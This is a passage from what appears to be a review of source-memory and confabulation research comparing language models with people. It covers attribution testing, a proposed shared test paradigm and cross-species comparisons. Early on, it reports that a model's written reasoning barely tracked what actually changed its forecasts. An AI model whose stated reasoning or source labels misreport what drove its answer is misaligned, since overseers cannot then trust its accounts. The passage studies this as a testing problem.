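A system that labels an item "user" is reporting on its own memory, and the report may not show what the system used. When Afendulev and colleagues replaced the document, their models kept naming the same source. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, how much a forecast changed after an article was removed correlated only weakly (0.22) with how much the model's written reasoning changed. Tests that remove or edit documents do not depend on such reports, so a tester should use both the tests and the system's labels and look for disagreements.

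Asking about sources can also improve performance during a test. Lindsay and Johnson's volunteers stopped making errors when asked to name the source. Nobody asks that question in ordinary use, so a good score on a source test may show only that a system can identify its sources when asked. The tester has to check the attributions in the system's normal answers to find out whether it does so unprompted.

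### A shared test for people and models

The thesis proposal *Development and Validation of a Paradigm for Eliciting Confabulation in Humans and LLMs* (Šardi and Repovš, 2025) describes a way to test people and language models with the same kind of task. It builds on the word-list experiments but aims to test long-term memory. Participants would receive ambiguous or misleading cues that they could answer correctly only by checking what came to mind. The researchers would record people's accuracy, reaction times and mental effort, and give models parallel tasks with prompts adapted for models. They expect models to confabulate more when a prompt is vague.

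The proposal has no results yet. Its assumption that current models have no flexible way to check what they recall is too strong for a system that can search its records again before answering. Adapting the prompts also means that a difference between people and models could come from the wording.

Ranjan and colleagues took a step towards a common test by using word pairs from a study of people. In that study, people were as certain when they misjudged the source of imagined words as when they judged it correctly, much like the models after a delay. But the two experiments differed in design and number of trials, so the comparison is only rough.

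A closer comparison would use the same items, four answers and mix of sources for people and machines, then fit the same model to both sets of results, so that their values for source memory and guessing were comparable. Schnider's picture task would also suit this, because participants judge whether an item is familiar from the present run or an earlier one. Equal values would not imply the same cause. A person with a *d* of 0.37 may have forgotten most of the sources or never taken them in, and the test cannot distinguish between the two. For an agent, a developer can open the store and see whether the labels are there.
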